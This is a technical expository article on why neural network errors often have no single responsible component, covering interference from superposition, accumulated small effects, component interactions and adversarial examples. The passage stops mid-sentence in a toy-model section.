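# Neural network failures with no responsible component: interference and distributed error

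## What it means to blame a component for an error

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets from examples. People choose the procedure and the examples, but nobody writes the rules that the trained network follows, so when it makes a mistake, there is no faulty line of code to find. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal workings of trained networks, look instead for the part of the network that produced the mistake. Sometimes they find one, but other mistakes arise from the way many parts combine, and an analyst who examines any of those parts alone finds no fault.

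### What a network computes

The basic unit is the neuron. It takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. One common function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. The network's activations are the numbers its neurons output on a particular input, so they change with the input even though the weights are fixed after training.

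The last layer gives each possible output a score, called a logit. An image classifier might have one logit for "cat" and another for "dog"; a language model has one for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. One such difference, the margin, is the logit of the right output minus the highest logit among the wrong outputs. If the margin is negative, the network's top choice is wrong, and explaining the error means explaining why the margin is negative.

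Most current language models are transformers. For each token in the text, a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as a generic encoding of the token. Each layer then adds to it. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens' streams, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of ordinary neurons, transforms the stream at a single position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the result after $L$ layers as a sum:

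$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the starting vector and the other terms are the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks. Each logit is the dot product of the final stream with a fixed vector for that token (the sum of the products of their corresponding entries). Apart from a normalisation step that rescales the stream, the margin is therefore also a sum, with one term per block. These separate terms make it look feasible to blame a block for an error, but a nonzero term is not evidence that the block is responsible, because the terms are present on every input, including those the network gets right.

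A component is any part of a network that an analyst can name and intervene on. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists token encodings, the residual stream, attention heads, MLP blocks, single neurons and learned features. Individual weights and whole layers also qualify.

### Features, directions and interference

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". Many researchers work on the hypothesis that features correspond to directions in the space of activations. The more strongly a feature is present, the further the activation vector extends along its direction. A later layer can read the feature by taking the dot product of the activation vector with that direction. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

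Writing a vector as a list of numbers requires a choice of axes, called a basis. An analyst can describe a network in terms of neurons, features or other directions. Inside an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes special. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call such a basis privileged in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The residual stream has no privileged basis. An engineer could rotate all its coordinates and adjust the surrounding weights to match, which would change the number at every coordinate but leave the network's behavior the same. Even in a privileged basis, features need not line up with neurons, and many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties.

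One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to one another, so some feature directions must overlap. It has room for vastly more directions that are *nearly* at right angles, and that is the room superposition exploits. Suppose feature $i$ has a direction $w_i$ of length one and an activation $a_i$. The activation vector is then $h = \sum_i a_i w_i$, and reading feature $j$ returns

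$$w_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(w_i \cdot w_j)$$

The first term is the feature's own activation. The second is interference: every other active feature adds its activation multiplied by its overlap with $j$. (Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a more general formula, in which the reading direction can differ from the feature's own direction and unmodelled noise adds a further term.)

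An example from Shi and colleagues puts three features in a plane with their directions 120 degrees apart, so each pair has an overlap of −1/2. Feature activations are never negative, and a ReLU follows each reading. If one feature is active at strength 1, the readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, which gives the correct result. If two are active at strength 1, each of them reads only 1/2. If all three are active at strength 1, the directions cancel and the activation vector is zero, the same as for an input with no features. No decoder could tell those two inputs apart, even though each direction works correctly when the other two features are absent.

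Training can make features share dimensions because features are usually sparse, meaning that few are active at once. For example, text about the Eiffel Tower is unlikely to need features for quantum physics (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*). Suppose two features must share one dimension, and each is present (with value 1) independently with probability $p$. If they point in opposite directions, the reading fails only when both are present and cancel, so the expected squared error is $2p^2$. If one feature gets the whole dimension and the other is always read as absent, the expected squared error is $p$. At $p = 0.01$, these errors are 0.0002 and 0.01, so sharing makes the average error fifty times smaller. The same arrangement that lowers the average error causes the occasional failure, so an analyst looking for a defect will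 not find one.

With many features, the overlaps can be small, but they cannot all be zero. For 10,000 unit-length directions in 1,000 dimensions, a standard geometric bound puts the root-mean-square overlap at 0.03 or more. Forty active features that each overlap with $j$ by +0.03 produce a reading of 1.2 for $j$ even when it is absent. Barez and colleagues point out that superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models, partly because polysemantic neurons can arise in other ways. Researchers often try to undo superposition with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

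### How analysts look for a culprit

Ablation removes or neutralises a component, typically by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. If the error disappears, the component was necessary for it, at least with the rest of the network unchanged. If nothing changes, the component may still matter, because other components can compensate for its loss. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) notes this problem for attention heads.

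Activation patching uses two runs of the network, usually on inputs that differ in one relevant detail. The analyst copies a component's activation from one run into the other and measures how much the output changes. A large change suggests that the component carries information about the difference between the inputs.

Attribution gives each component a score that estimates how much it contributed to the output. A fast version scores all components at once by multiplying each component's gradient (the rate at which the margin changes as the component's activation changes) by the change in its activation. This assumes that the margin changes in proportion to the activation, so the estimate can be badly wrong for large changes.

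A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. Its success shows that the information is present at that point in the network, but later layers may not use it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes distinguishing presence from use one of its principles.

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a multiple of some direction to its activations. If adding a supposed "French" direction makes the model's output French, the direction has a causal effect. Under superposition, though, adding it also changes the measured value of every feature whose direction overlaps with it.

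Much of the work with these tools rests on the assumption that finding where a network makes an error shows what to fix. Localisation is the claim that a small, identifiable set of components produces a behaviour. Zhang and colleagues build their survey on this sequence, first locating the components responsible and then intervening on them. Barez and colleagues also call localisation a standard first step, but warn that even a causally confirmed mechanism does not automatically give reliable control over the behaviour.

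Blaming a single component for an error is sometimes justified. Suppose a shop's language model answers questions about a price list, and it quotes the old price whenever the list shows an old price beside a sale price. On a typical failing question, the margin in favor of the sale price is −2. An analyst ablates the model's 144 attention heads one at a time. Ablating any of 143 heads changes the margin by less than 0.1. Ablating the remaining head raises it by 3, to +1, and the model quotes the sale price. This head's attention pattern shows that it copies the first number after the product's name. Patching its activation from a failing run into a healthy one makes the healthy run fail. With the head disabled, the model answers other questions as well as before. The analyst can then fairly say that this head causes the error, and disabling it is a reasonable repair.

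### Three ways to have no culprit

Interference, which can happen with as few as two features, is the first way an error can occur without a responsible component of this kind. The network misreads one feature because the directions of other active features overlap with its own. Those other features may all describe the input correctly, and the network may need every one of them for something else. The error comes from the angles between these directions, which are relations between parts and can't be found in any part by itself.

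Accumulation can cause an error when many small contributions add up, even if their directions don't overlap. Suppose the margin would be +2, but 1,000 components each lower it by 0.003, for a total loss of 3 and a final margin of −1. Ablating any one component recovers 0.003, and ablating any ten recovers 0.03. The analyst would have to neutralise 334 of them to correct the output, and any 334 would do, so there is no reason to name one set over another.

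In an interaction, components that are harmless alone cause an error together. Suppose components A and B each have a normal state and an unusual one, and the margin is +2 unless both are in their unusual states, when it is −1. An analyst who starts from the healthy run and patches in one unusual state at a time measures no effect for either component, and so blames neither. An analyst who starts from the failing run finds that restoring either component to its normal state raises the margin by 3, and so blames each for the entire error. The two experiments are equally sound, but their results differ because the effect of each component depends on the state of the other.

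Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give the general bookkeeping. When an analyst patches a set of components together, the joint effect equals the sum of their individual effects plus a correction for every group of two or more. For A and B, with $Y$ standing for the margin,

$$Y_{\text{none}} - Y_{AB} = (Y_{\text{none}} - Y_A) + (Y_{\text{none}} - Y_B) + (Y_A + Y_B - Y_{\text{none}} - Y_{AB})$$

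which in the example is 3 = 0 + 0 + 3. The whole error sits in the last bracket, which belongs to the pair. Twenty components already have 1,048,555 groups of two or more, so checking them all is rarely practical. The corrections vanish if the margin responds to the patched components in straight lines. Real networks contain nonlinear functions at every layer, so there is no general reason to expect that.

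Real failures can mix these mechanisms. Interference from forty neighbours is also an accumulation, and accumulation becomes interaction when a ReLU stays at zero until several contributions together push its input above zero. The distinction still matters for repair, because a change at a single point may fix an interaction, as restoring either A or B did, but won't fix an accumulation of a thousand equal contributions.

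### Responsible in which units?

Whether any component is responsible for an error always depends on which units count as components. If a feature misfires and its direction is spread evenly over 100 neurons, each neuron supplies 1% of the faulty reading. An analyst who works with neurons will correctly report a distributed failure, while one who works with feature directions will correctly report a single faulty component. Interference is less sensitive to the choice of axes because, as Shi and colleagues stress, rotating the coordinates leaves the overlaps between directions unchanged. But it does depend on which directions the analyst counts as features, and usage varies. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that "feature" may refer to a neuron, a direction, an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary or a node in a circuit.

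Choosing units so that one component accounts for an error is useful only if those units also predict something beyond that error. In a transformer's final residual stream, one direction always accounts for the whole error, namely the difference between the vector for the right token and the vector for the wrong one. Blaming that direction only restates that the network scored the wrong token higher. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) accordingly treats the usefulness of any way of dividing up a network as a hypothesis that experiments can refute, and Hu and colleagues ask researchers to treat the choice between neurons, features, heads and circuits the same way.

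A distributed failure, then, is an error that no small set of components accounts for, given a stated choice of what counts as a component. What counts as small depends on how one measures the error's spread across components. Whether a wide spread is reason enough to blame no component is a separate question.

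## A classifier misled by tiny changes to every input dimension

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a network gets it wrong but a person would not. For example, an altered photograph of a panda still looks like a panda, but the network gives it another label. To keep the change small, many researchers limit the largest change to any single input number (the maximum norm), while others limit the square root of the sum of the squared changes (the Euclidean norm).

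Adversarial examples are the simplest real case of small effects accumulating. An attacker can make a linear classifier mislabel a colour photograph with 150,528 changes that each move the score by about 0.00001.

### Adding up the shifts

A linear classifier for two classes is a single neuron with $d$ weighted inputs and no nonlinear function, and it picks a class by the sign of its total. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked out how far an attacker can move that total by changing each input by at most $\epsilon$. A change of $\delta_i$ to input $i$ moves the score by $w_i \delta_i$. To push the score down as far as possible, the attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and raises every input that has a negative weight by $\epsilon$. Every term then has the same sign, and the score moves by

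$$\Delta s = -\epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i| = -\epsilon\, m\, d$$

where $m$ is the average absolute weight. The limit on each change stays at $\epsilon$ however many inputs there are, but the number of terms in the sum grows with $d$.

Digital images usually store each colour value in 8 bits, so the smallest change the format can record is 1/255 of the full range. Suppose every weight has size $1/\sqrt{d}$, which makes the squares of the weights add up to one. The attack then moves the score by $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. With $\epsilon = 1/255$:

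| Image | Inputs | Shift from the attack | Contribution of each input | Typical shift if the signs are random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28×28, greyscale | 784 | 0.11 | 0.00014 | 0.004 |
| 32×32, colour | 3,072 | 0.22 | 0.00007 | 0.004 |
| 224×224, colour | 150,528 | 1.5 | 0.00001 | 0.004 |

The last column shows why ordinary camera noise of the same size does no harm. When the signs are random, the terms mostly cancel, and the typical shift is $\epsilon$ regardless of the number of inputs. The attack on the largest image produces a shift 388 times as large because it matches every sign.

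Suppose the photograph originally scored +1 and the attack lowers its score to about −0.5. Restoring one input raises the score by 0.00001. An analyst would have to restore about 51,600 inputs to correct the answer, and any 51,600 would do. The analyst can't single out a faulty weight either, since all the weights have the same size and together they classify the original photograph correctly.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on logistic regression, a linear classifier that turns its score into a probability. They trained it to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of 28×28 digit images, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at $\epsilon = 0.25$. A change of that size is a quarter of the pixel range and plainly visible, but people can still read the digits. For deeper networks, they used the signs of the gradient of the training loss (the quantity that training minimises)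 with respect to the inputs, instead of the signs of the weights. This fast gradient sign method made a multilayer network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits at the same $\epsilon$. On a large photograph, changing each input by 0.007 changed the label assigned by the image classifier GoogLeNet. The researchers took the success of such a crude method as evidence that deep networks behave nearly linearly around their inputs.

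A control experiment supports the role of matched signs. The multilayer network still misclassified 86.2% of the adversarial digits after training with random changes of $\pm\epsilon$ added to every pixel. A similar network trained on adversarial examples misclassified only 17.9%.

### From one neuron to a deep network

The shift $\epsilon m d$ grows as $\sqrt{d}$ rather than $d$, because the average weight $m$ shrinks as inputs are added. Before training, engineers set a network's weights at random with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs each neuron has, so that signals keep roughly the same size from layer to layer. A typical weight is therefore about $1/\sqrt{d}$, as in the table. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) accounted for this in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* and proved that the same $\sqrt{d}$ rate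 holds for a wide class of deep networks.

To a first-order approximation, the loss responds linearly to a small change in the input, so the worst change of at most $\epsilon$ per pixel raises the loss by about $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradients. The gradient at each input is a sum over all paths from that input to the output, where each path contributes the product of its weights. A wider network has more paths, but the standard initialisation also gives it smaller weights, and the two effects cancel exactly. Each input therefore has a gradient of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, regardless of the network's depth or width, and the sum over all $d$ inputs is about $\sqrt{d}$. Attacks measured by the Euclidean norm have the same dependence on $d$ if the permitted radius grows as $\sqrt{d}$, which keeps the change per pixel constant.

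The proof needs several assumptions:

- Every neuron outside the input layer feeds a ReLU, and the ReLUs zero out half their inputs independently of the weights.
- The neurons form layers, and no path passes through a layer twice.
- Weights have mean zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the neuron.
- Weights in different layers are independent, and different weights of one neuron are uncorrelated.
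- For the result about individual inputs, every input must also have the same pattern of connections on its way to the output.

Fully connected networks meet the last condition, and convolutional networks, which slide small shared filters across an image, nearly do, except at the borders. The theorem doesn't cover networks with residual connections, which include transformers.

At initialisation, then, a network's vulnerability does not depend on a badly chosen layer. But training destroys the independence of the weights, so the result has to be tested on trained networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, and enlarged the images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels. They trained a convolutional network for each image size and each strength of adversarial training, in which the network learns from images attacked during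 training. All the networks had the same number of parameters. After ordinary training, the summed gradients still grew in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, and vulnerability rose with them, while accuracy on clean images was the same at every size. Stronger adversarial training slowed this growth and eventually removed it, at about the point where accuracy began to fall. They also shrank about 80,000 photographs from 256×256 and found essentially the same dependence on size.

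During training, the gradients shrank on the training images and grew on the test images, and the gap between the two also widened in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks may tend to return to their initial gradient properties away from the training points. Continuing to train after the training loss had stopped falling sometimes improved accuracy slightly, but made the networks much less robust.

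### Correlated pixels and tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, had already objected that the linear account should compare the attacker's shift with the score of an ordinary image. Adding inputs increases the shift, but it can increase that score just as fast, leaving the ratio constant. They enlarged the 3s and 7s of MNIST from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels by interpolation, added a little noise and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling either one on 99% of the test digits took a change of about 0.16 per pixel, although the larger images had more than 50 times as many pixels.

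They also built a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of each 100×100 image was random noise, and the right half was entirely black for one class and entirely white for the other. The trained classifier ignored the left half and weighted the right half evenly. An attacker has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the classifier's boundary, and a person would also call that image halfway between the classes. The many small shifts still add up, but they have a very large margin to overcome.

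Enlarging images left the linear classifier's vulnerability unchanged but made Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' networks more vulnerable. The way the pixels are copied can explain both results. Suppose each pixel becomes a $b \times b$ block of identical copies. Only the sum of the block's weights then affects a natural image's score. The attacker can change each copy separately, so the shift depends on the sum of the weights' absolute values. If all the weights in a block are equal, the two sums have the same size and the attacker gains nothing from the enlargement. A linear classifier with a penalty on large weights learns roughly this solution, because equal weights give the required sum with the smallest penalty. Randomly initialised weights have mixed signs, which partly cancel for the natural image but never for the attacker. The attacker therefore gains a factor of $b$, which is 8 when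 a 32×32 image becomes 256×256. Ordinary training puts little pressure on the network to remove the mixed signs, because the copies are identical in every training image.

So the larger images are not inherently harder to classify robustly. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) contains a proof that, for MNIST images enlarged in this way, every possible classifier is vulnerable to changes of a given size per pixel on the large images if and only if every possible classifier is equally vulnerable on the small ones.

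Copied pixels are an extreme case of the mechanism that Tanay and Griffin call boundary tilting. Natural images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Let $b$ be the direction that separates the class averages and $z$ a direction at right angles to it along which the data barely vary. A classifier can use the weight vector

$$w = \cos\theta \; b + \sin\theta \; z$$

and still sort natural images correctly at large values of $\theta$, because the $z$ part contributes almost nothing to their scores. The boundary, however, has tilted towards the data. If a class average lies at distance 1 from the upright boundary, its distance from the tilted one is $\cos\theta$, which is 0.16 at 81 degrees and 0.017 at 89 degrees. In an example with variance 1 in the useful direction and one millionth along $z$, Tanay and Griffin calculate that tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees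 changes the classification of only 0.2% of the data. They found that weak regularisation (a weak penalty on large weights) lets a classifier tilt in order to fit accidents of the training set, and that strong regularisation pulls the boundary upright again.

This objection corrects the linear account but keeps accumulation as part of it. A tilted linear classifier still fails because $\epsilon \sum |w_i|$ exceeds the margin. Tanay and Griffin add that the sum is large relative to the margin because much of the weight vector lies in directions that natural images don't use. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing this tilt. The results on enlarged CIFAR-10 images fit the conjecture well. Strong adversarial training gave the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability at every size, as if the network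 had first shrunk the images back to 32×32.

Tilting also affects whether the failure has a responsible component. If a classifier tilts along one direction, the failure is spread over many pixels, but an analyst who works with directions instead of pixels can identify that direction and delete it from the weights to repair the classifier. In the enlarged CIFAR-10 images, though, 193,536 of the 196,608 dimensions never vary in natural data. Deleting all of them would amount to shrinking the image, which is a sensible repair but doesn't identify a faulty part.

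A separate objection is that the linear account may not extend to deep networks. A ReLU network is piecewise linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version lie on different linear pieces, and that a line in the fast gradient sign direction crosses significantly more pieces than a line in a random direction. The paper treats this as falsifying the linear account. The result shows that the network isn't exactly linear between the two images, but the slope may change only a little from piece to piece, in which case the linear sum is still roughly right. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found an almost exact relationship between average gradient size and vulnerability for changes of 0.5% of the pixel range, which is hard to explain if first-order effects are unimportant. There is less reason to trust the approximation for much larger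 changes.

### Rare errors close to almost every point

Another argument starts from the geometry of the data and assumes nothing about weights. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on a task where the right answer is always known. The network had to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. After training on 50 million points, it made no errors on 20 million new random points. A search along the sphere's surface still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The same search found no errors when the spheres had fewer than 100 dimensions.

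Their theorem explains how errors can be so rare and so close. On a sphere in $n$ dimensions, any single coordinate of a random point is roughly normally distributed with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$. Nearly all points therefore lie close to the equator, whichever axis one picks. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the sphere wrong. The arrangement that keeps these errors as far as possible from everything else is a single cap around a pole, but in high dimensions a cap with 1% of the surface has to reach down to a height of $2.33/\sqrt{n}$. A typical point near the equator is only about that far from it. In general the average distance to the nearest error is at most of order

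$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $p$ is the accuracy and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For $n = 500$, an error rate of 1% puts the nearest error at about 0.10. Doubling that distance would require an error rate of about 1 in 600,000. The bound holds for every classifier, and networks of three different designs came close to it in the experiments.

The simplest network in the study is the most useful for the question of blame. It squares its hidden units, so its output on a rotated input $z$ is $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2 - 1$, and it classifies every point correctly exactly when all 500 coefficients $\alpha_i$ lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the coefficients were outside that range, but the network made no errors on 20 million random test points. On the inner sphere the squares $z_i^2$ add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted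 average of the coefficients. A typical point gives them all similar weight, so coefficients that are too low offset those that are too high. An attacker shifts weight towards the coefficients that are too high. The network therefore has hundreds of identifiable faults and is accurate because they offset one another, though only an artificial task supplies the standard needed to identify them.

The theorem applies only to classifiers that make some errors, so it does not show that errors are inevitable. The same squaring network reached a perfect solution when it had unlimited training data. But when Gilmer and colleagues started a network from a perfect solution and continued training, adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps, because the average loss can improve while the worst case deteriorates.

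Real images are not spread evenly over a sphere, and Gilmer and colleagues measured how much that matters for MNIST. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the images and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. For an ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to the nearest error was 1.3. Geometry would have allowed errors about five times as far away, so it can't fully explain why they are so near. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also says that the sphere argument probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

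Other theorems of this family replace the sphere with a cube of possible images. The main one in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* puts the probability that an image is either misclassified or has an adversarial example at

$$P \ge 1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi d \gamma}}{2\pi\sqrt{d\gamma}}$$

or more, where $\gamma$ is the mean squared change per input and $U$ is the highest probability density that the image's class reaches anywhere. If $U$ stays fixed, this approaches 1 as $d$ grows. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, checked whether it does stay fixed. They estimated the volume of a box around each class of images and found that it shrank at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda d}$. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average $\lambda$ rose from 0.80 at 32×32 to 2.91 at 96×96. As the volume shrinks,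 $U$ must grow at least as fast as $e^{\lambda d}$. Successful attacks have a $\gamma$ of 0.0001 or less, so the factor $e^{-\pi d\gamma}$ is far too weak to compensate, and the bound falls below zero. The volume estimates are rough, because the researchers had to generate tens of thousands of altered copies per class to compute them, but the mismatch is enormous.

### Dimension and robustness in recent work

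Research from 2025 and 2026 has strengthened the case that vulnerability grows with dimension but has not settled why. The main theoretical advance concerns networks with random weights. Earlier proofs that adversarial examples exist covered fully connected networks, and Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, extended them to convolutional networks, including ReLU networks of constant depth, without giving a method for finding the examples. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, then showed that a single gradient step finds one at a distance of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ from an input $x$, which is essentially the smallest distance possible.

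Their proof goes beyond the first-order approximation. With high probability, the network's output at $x$ has size at most $a$ and its gradient there has length at least $C$, and neither constant depends on the number of inputs. Within a distance of $2a/C$, the gradient changes by at most $C/3$, so the slope stays at $2C/3$ or more. Moving that whole distance along the gradient therefore changes the output by at least $4a/3$, which is more than $a$, so the output changes sign. An input whose entries have size around 1 has length $\sqrt{d}$, so a step of constant length changes each entry by only about $1/\sqrt{d}$. The theorem requires a constant number of layers whose widths don't grow too much, and smooth activation functions, which excludes the ReLU itself. Random networks have learned nothing, so neither bad training data nor a badly learned feature can explain their failure.

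Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran the broadest test on trained networks, training 192 of them across four architectures, four training or defence methods, three sets of images and four resolutions from 64×64 to 400×400. They made the smaller images by shrinking large photographs, which avoids the artificial redundancy of copied pixels. For the most robust network at each resolution, they measured the mean squared change that fooled it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. That change fell from the lowest resolution to the highest by a factor of about 6 for food photographs, and by more than 20 for AI-generated images that the network had to match to the system that made them.

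A strict $\sqrt{d}$ law would predict a factor of 39. The factors for undefended networks fell on both sides of that, from less than 3 for the architecture ResNet-50 on vegetable seeds to about 130 for ResNet-50 on the generated images. The direction of the effect is clear, but its rate varies, which is to be expected because these networks started from pretrained weights and a larger photograph contains real extra detail. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect comes mainly from the geometry of the data or from the design of the networks.

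In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) study the inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, most of which no person would recognise. They started with random noise, adjusted it until the network was at least 90% confident of a class, and measured how many dimensions the resulting images varied in. For a standard network on CIFAR-10, the images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class by the same measure. A set that extends in so many dimensions passes close to every image. Across 18 networks, those with smaller confident regions were more robust, but even the most robust network's regions were far larger than those of natural images.

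The correlation is informative, but the explanation is partly circular. If a network needs only a small adjustment to become confident about noise, the adjusted images will keep nearly all the variation of the original noise. Citing the high dimension then only restates that a confident answer is always nearby, without explaining why. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes superposition as the reason. Another possibility is that networks rely on faint patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people.

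### When one pixel is enough

Some adversarial examples change only one pixel, so they don't involve accumulation over the input. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) allowed a change of any size to a single pixel, and used an evolutionary algorithm to find the pixel and its new colour. The algorithm keeps and varies the most promising candidates and requires only the network's output probabilities. The attack succeeded on 68.36% of the test images in one version of CIFAR-10 and 16.04% of those in ImageNet. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) gives success rates between 22.6% and 35.2% for three networks on the original version of CIFAR-10, where the attack had less freedom.

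The linear account with evenly sized weights can't explain failures caused by changing one pixel. In a 32×32 colour image, each weight would be about 0.018, so moving all three colour values of one pixel across their full range would shift the score by at most 0.054. Changing every input by 8/255, a common limit in research on CIFAR-10, would shift it by 1.7. A network that fails when one pixel changes must either respond unusually strongly to that pixel or have had a very small margin on the original image. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) treats this weakness as distinct from vulnerability to spread-out attacks, and notes that a network vulnerable to one kind of attack may resist the other.

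With these attacks, an analyst can identify a cause in the input. *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) lists the pixels that can flip a network's answer for particular MNIST digits. An image of a 2 had one such pixel out of 784, and an image of a 7 had 47. Restoring the changed pixel restores the answer, which no single pixel could do in the spread-out attack. The paper also reports pairs of pixels that flip the answer together although neither does so alone, so the cause is still only two pixels. Only ablation or patching could show whether the effect also passes through only a few neurons inside the network.

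## A small network that stores 100 features in 20 dimensions

An attacker makes small shifts add up by matching their signs. In a network that stores features in superposition, ordinary inputs can produce a similar sum by chance. This is simplest to study in a toy model whose data the experimenters generate, so they know every feature.

### What the toy model learns

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of $n$ feature values into $m$ numbers and then recover the list. The network multiplies the list $x$ by a matrix $W$, whose column $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. It then reads each feature back along the same direction, adds a bias and applies a ReLU:

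$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

In the training data, each feature is zero with a fixed probability (the sparsity) and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$, with more weight on features the experimenters designate as important.

The runs included 80 features in 20 dimensions and 400 in 30. When every feature is active on every input, the network stores the $m$ most important features at right angles to each other, where $m$ is the number of dimensions, and doesn't store the rest. As the features become sparser, it stores more of them, and the less important ones start to share dimensions in pairs that point in opposite directions. At high sparsity, every feature overlaps with others and the biases become negative. A version without the ReLU never stores more than $m$ features, however sparse they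 are.

A network with 100 features and 20 dimensions is a convenient size for seeing why. Suppose each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others. Then 37% of inputs have no active feature, 37% have exactly one, 18% have two and 8% have three or more. Inputs with a single active feature therefore matter a great deal in training. If the active feature has value 1, the loss on these inputs, added up over the possible active features, is

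$$\sum_i I_i\left(1 - \text{ReLU}(\|W_i\|^2 + b_i)\right)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\, \text{ReLU}(W_i \cdot W_j + b_j)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The first sum measures how badly the network recovers the active feature, and it shrinks as the network stores more features. The second sum is the interference on absent features. In a network without the ReLU, an overlap of either sign adds to the second sum, and Elhage and colleagues show that storing an extra feature is then never worth the cost. With the ReLU, a negative overlap costs nothing on these inputs. A negative bias extends the exemption to positive overlaps no larger than the bias.

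With a bias of −0.25, an absent feature that picks up 0.22 from a neighbour correctly reads zero, but an active feature at full strength reads only 0.75. The network can compensate by making the direction longer. A squared length of 1.25 restores the full-strength reading to 1, though a feature at strength 0.2 or below still reads zero. Longer directions also have larger overlaps, so the 0.22 becomes 0.28, which the bias no longer fully cancels. Training settles on a compromise between these effects. Once it has converged, errors remain, but no small change to a direction or a bias lowers the average loss.

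Many of the errors occur when several features are active at once. The trained networks limit this interference by how they arrange the features' directions. In the runs with 400 equally important features, the directions formed small groups, such as opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra, with each group at right angles to the others. A feature in a pentagon therefore gets interference only from the other four. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the neatness of these shapes is partly peculiar to the toy model. The shapes could also help only so much here, because 20 dimensions have room for just 40 features in pairs or 50 in pentagons. A network that stores 100 must let each feature overlap with more of the others.

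An attacker can also exploit these overlaps. A later article in the Transformer Circuits Thread treats them as connections in their own right and calls them interference weights.

### How many active features it takes

Random directions approximate the trained ones reasonably well when features are this crowded. The overlap of two random directions of length one in $m$ dimensions averages zero, and its typical size is $1/\sqrt{m}$. In 20 dimensions that is 0.22, close to 0.20, the lowest root-mean-square overlap that any arrangement of 100 directions can reach.

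Suppose $k$ features are active at full strength and an analyst reads a different feature, which is absent. Each active feature adds its overlap, and because the signs are random, the variances of these contributions add up. The typical total is

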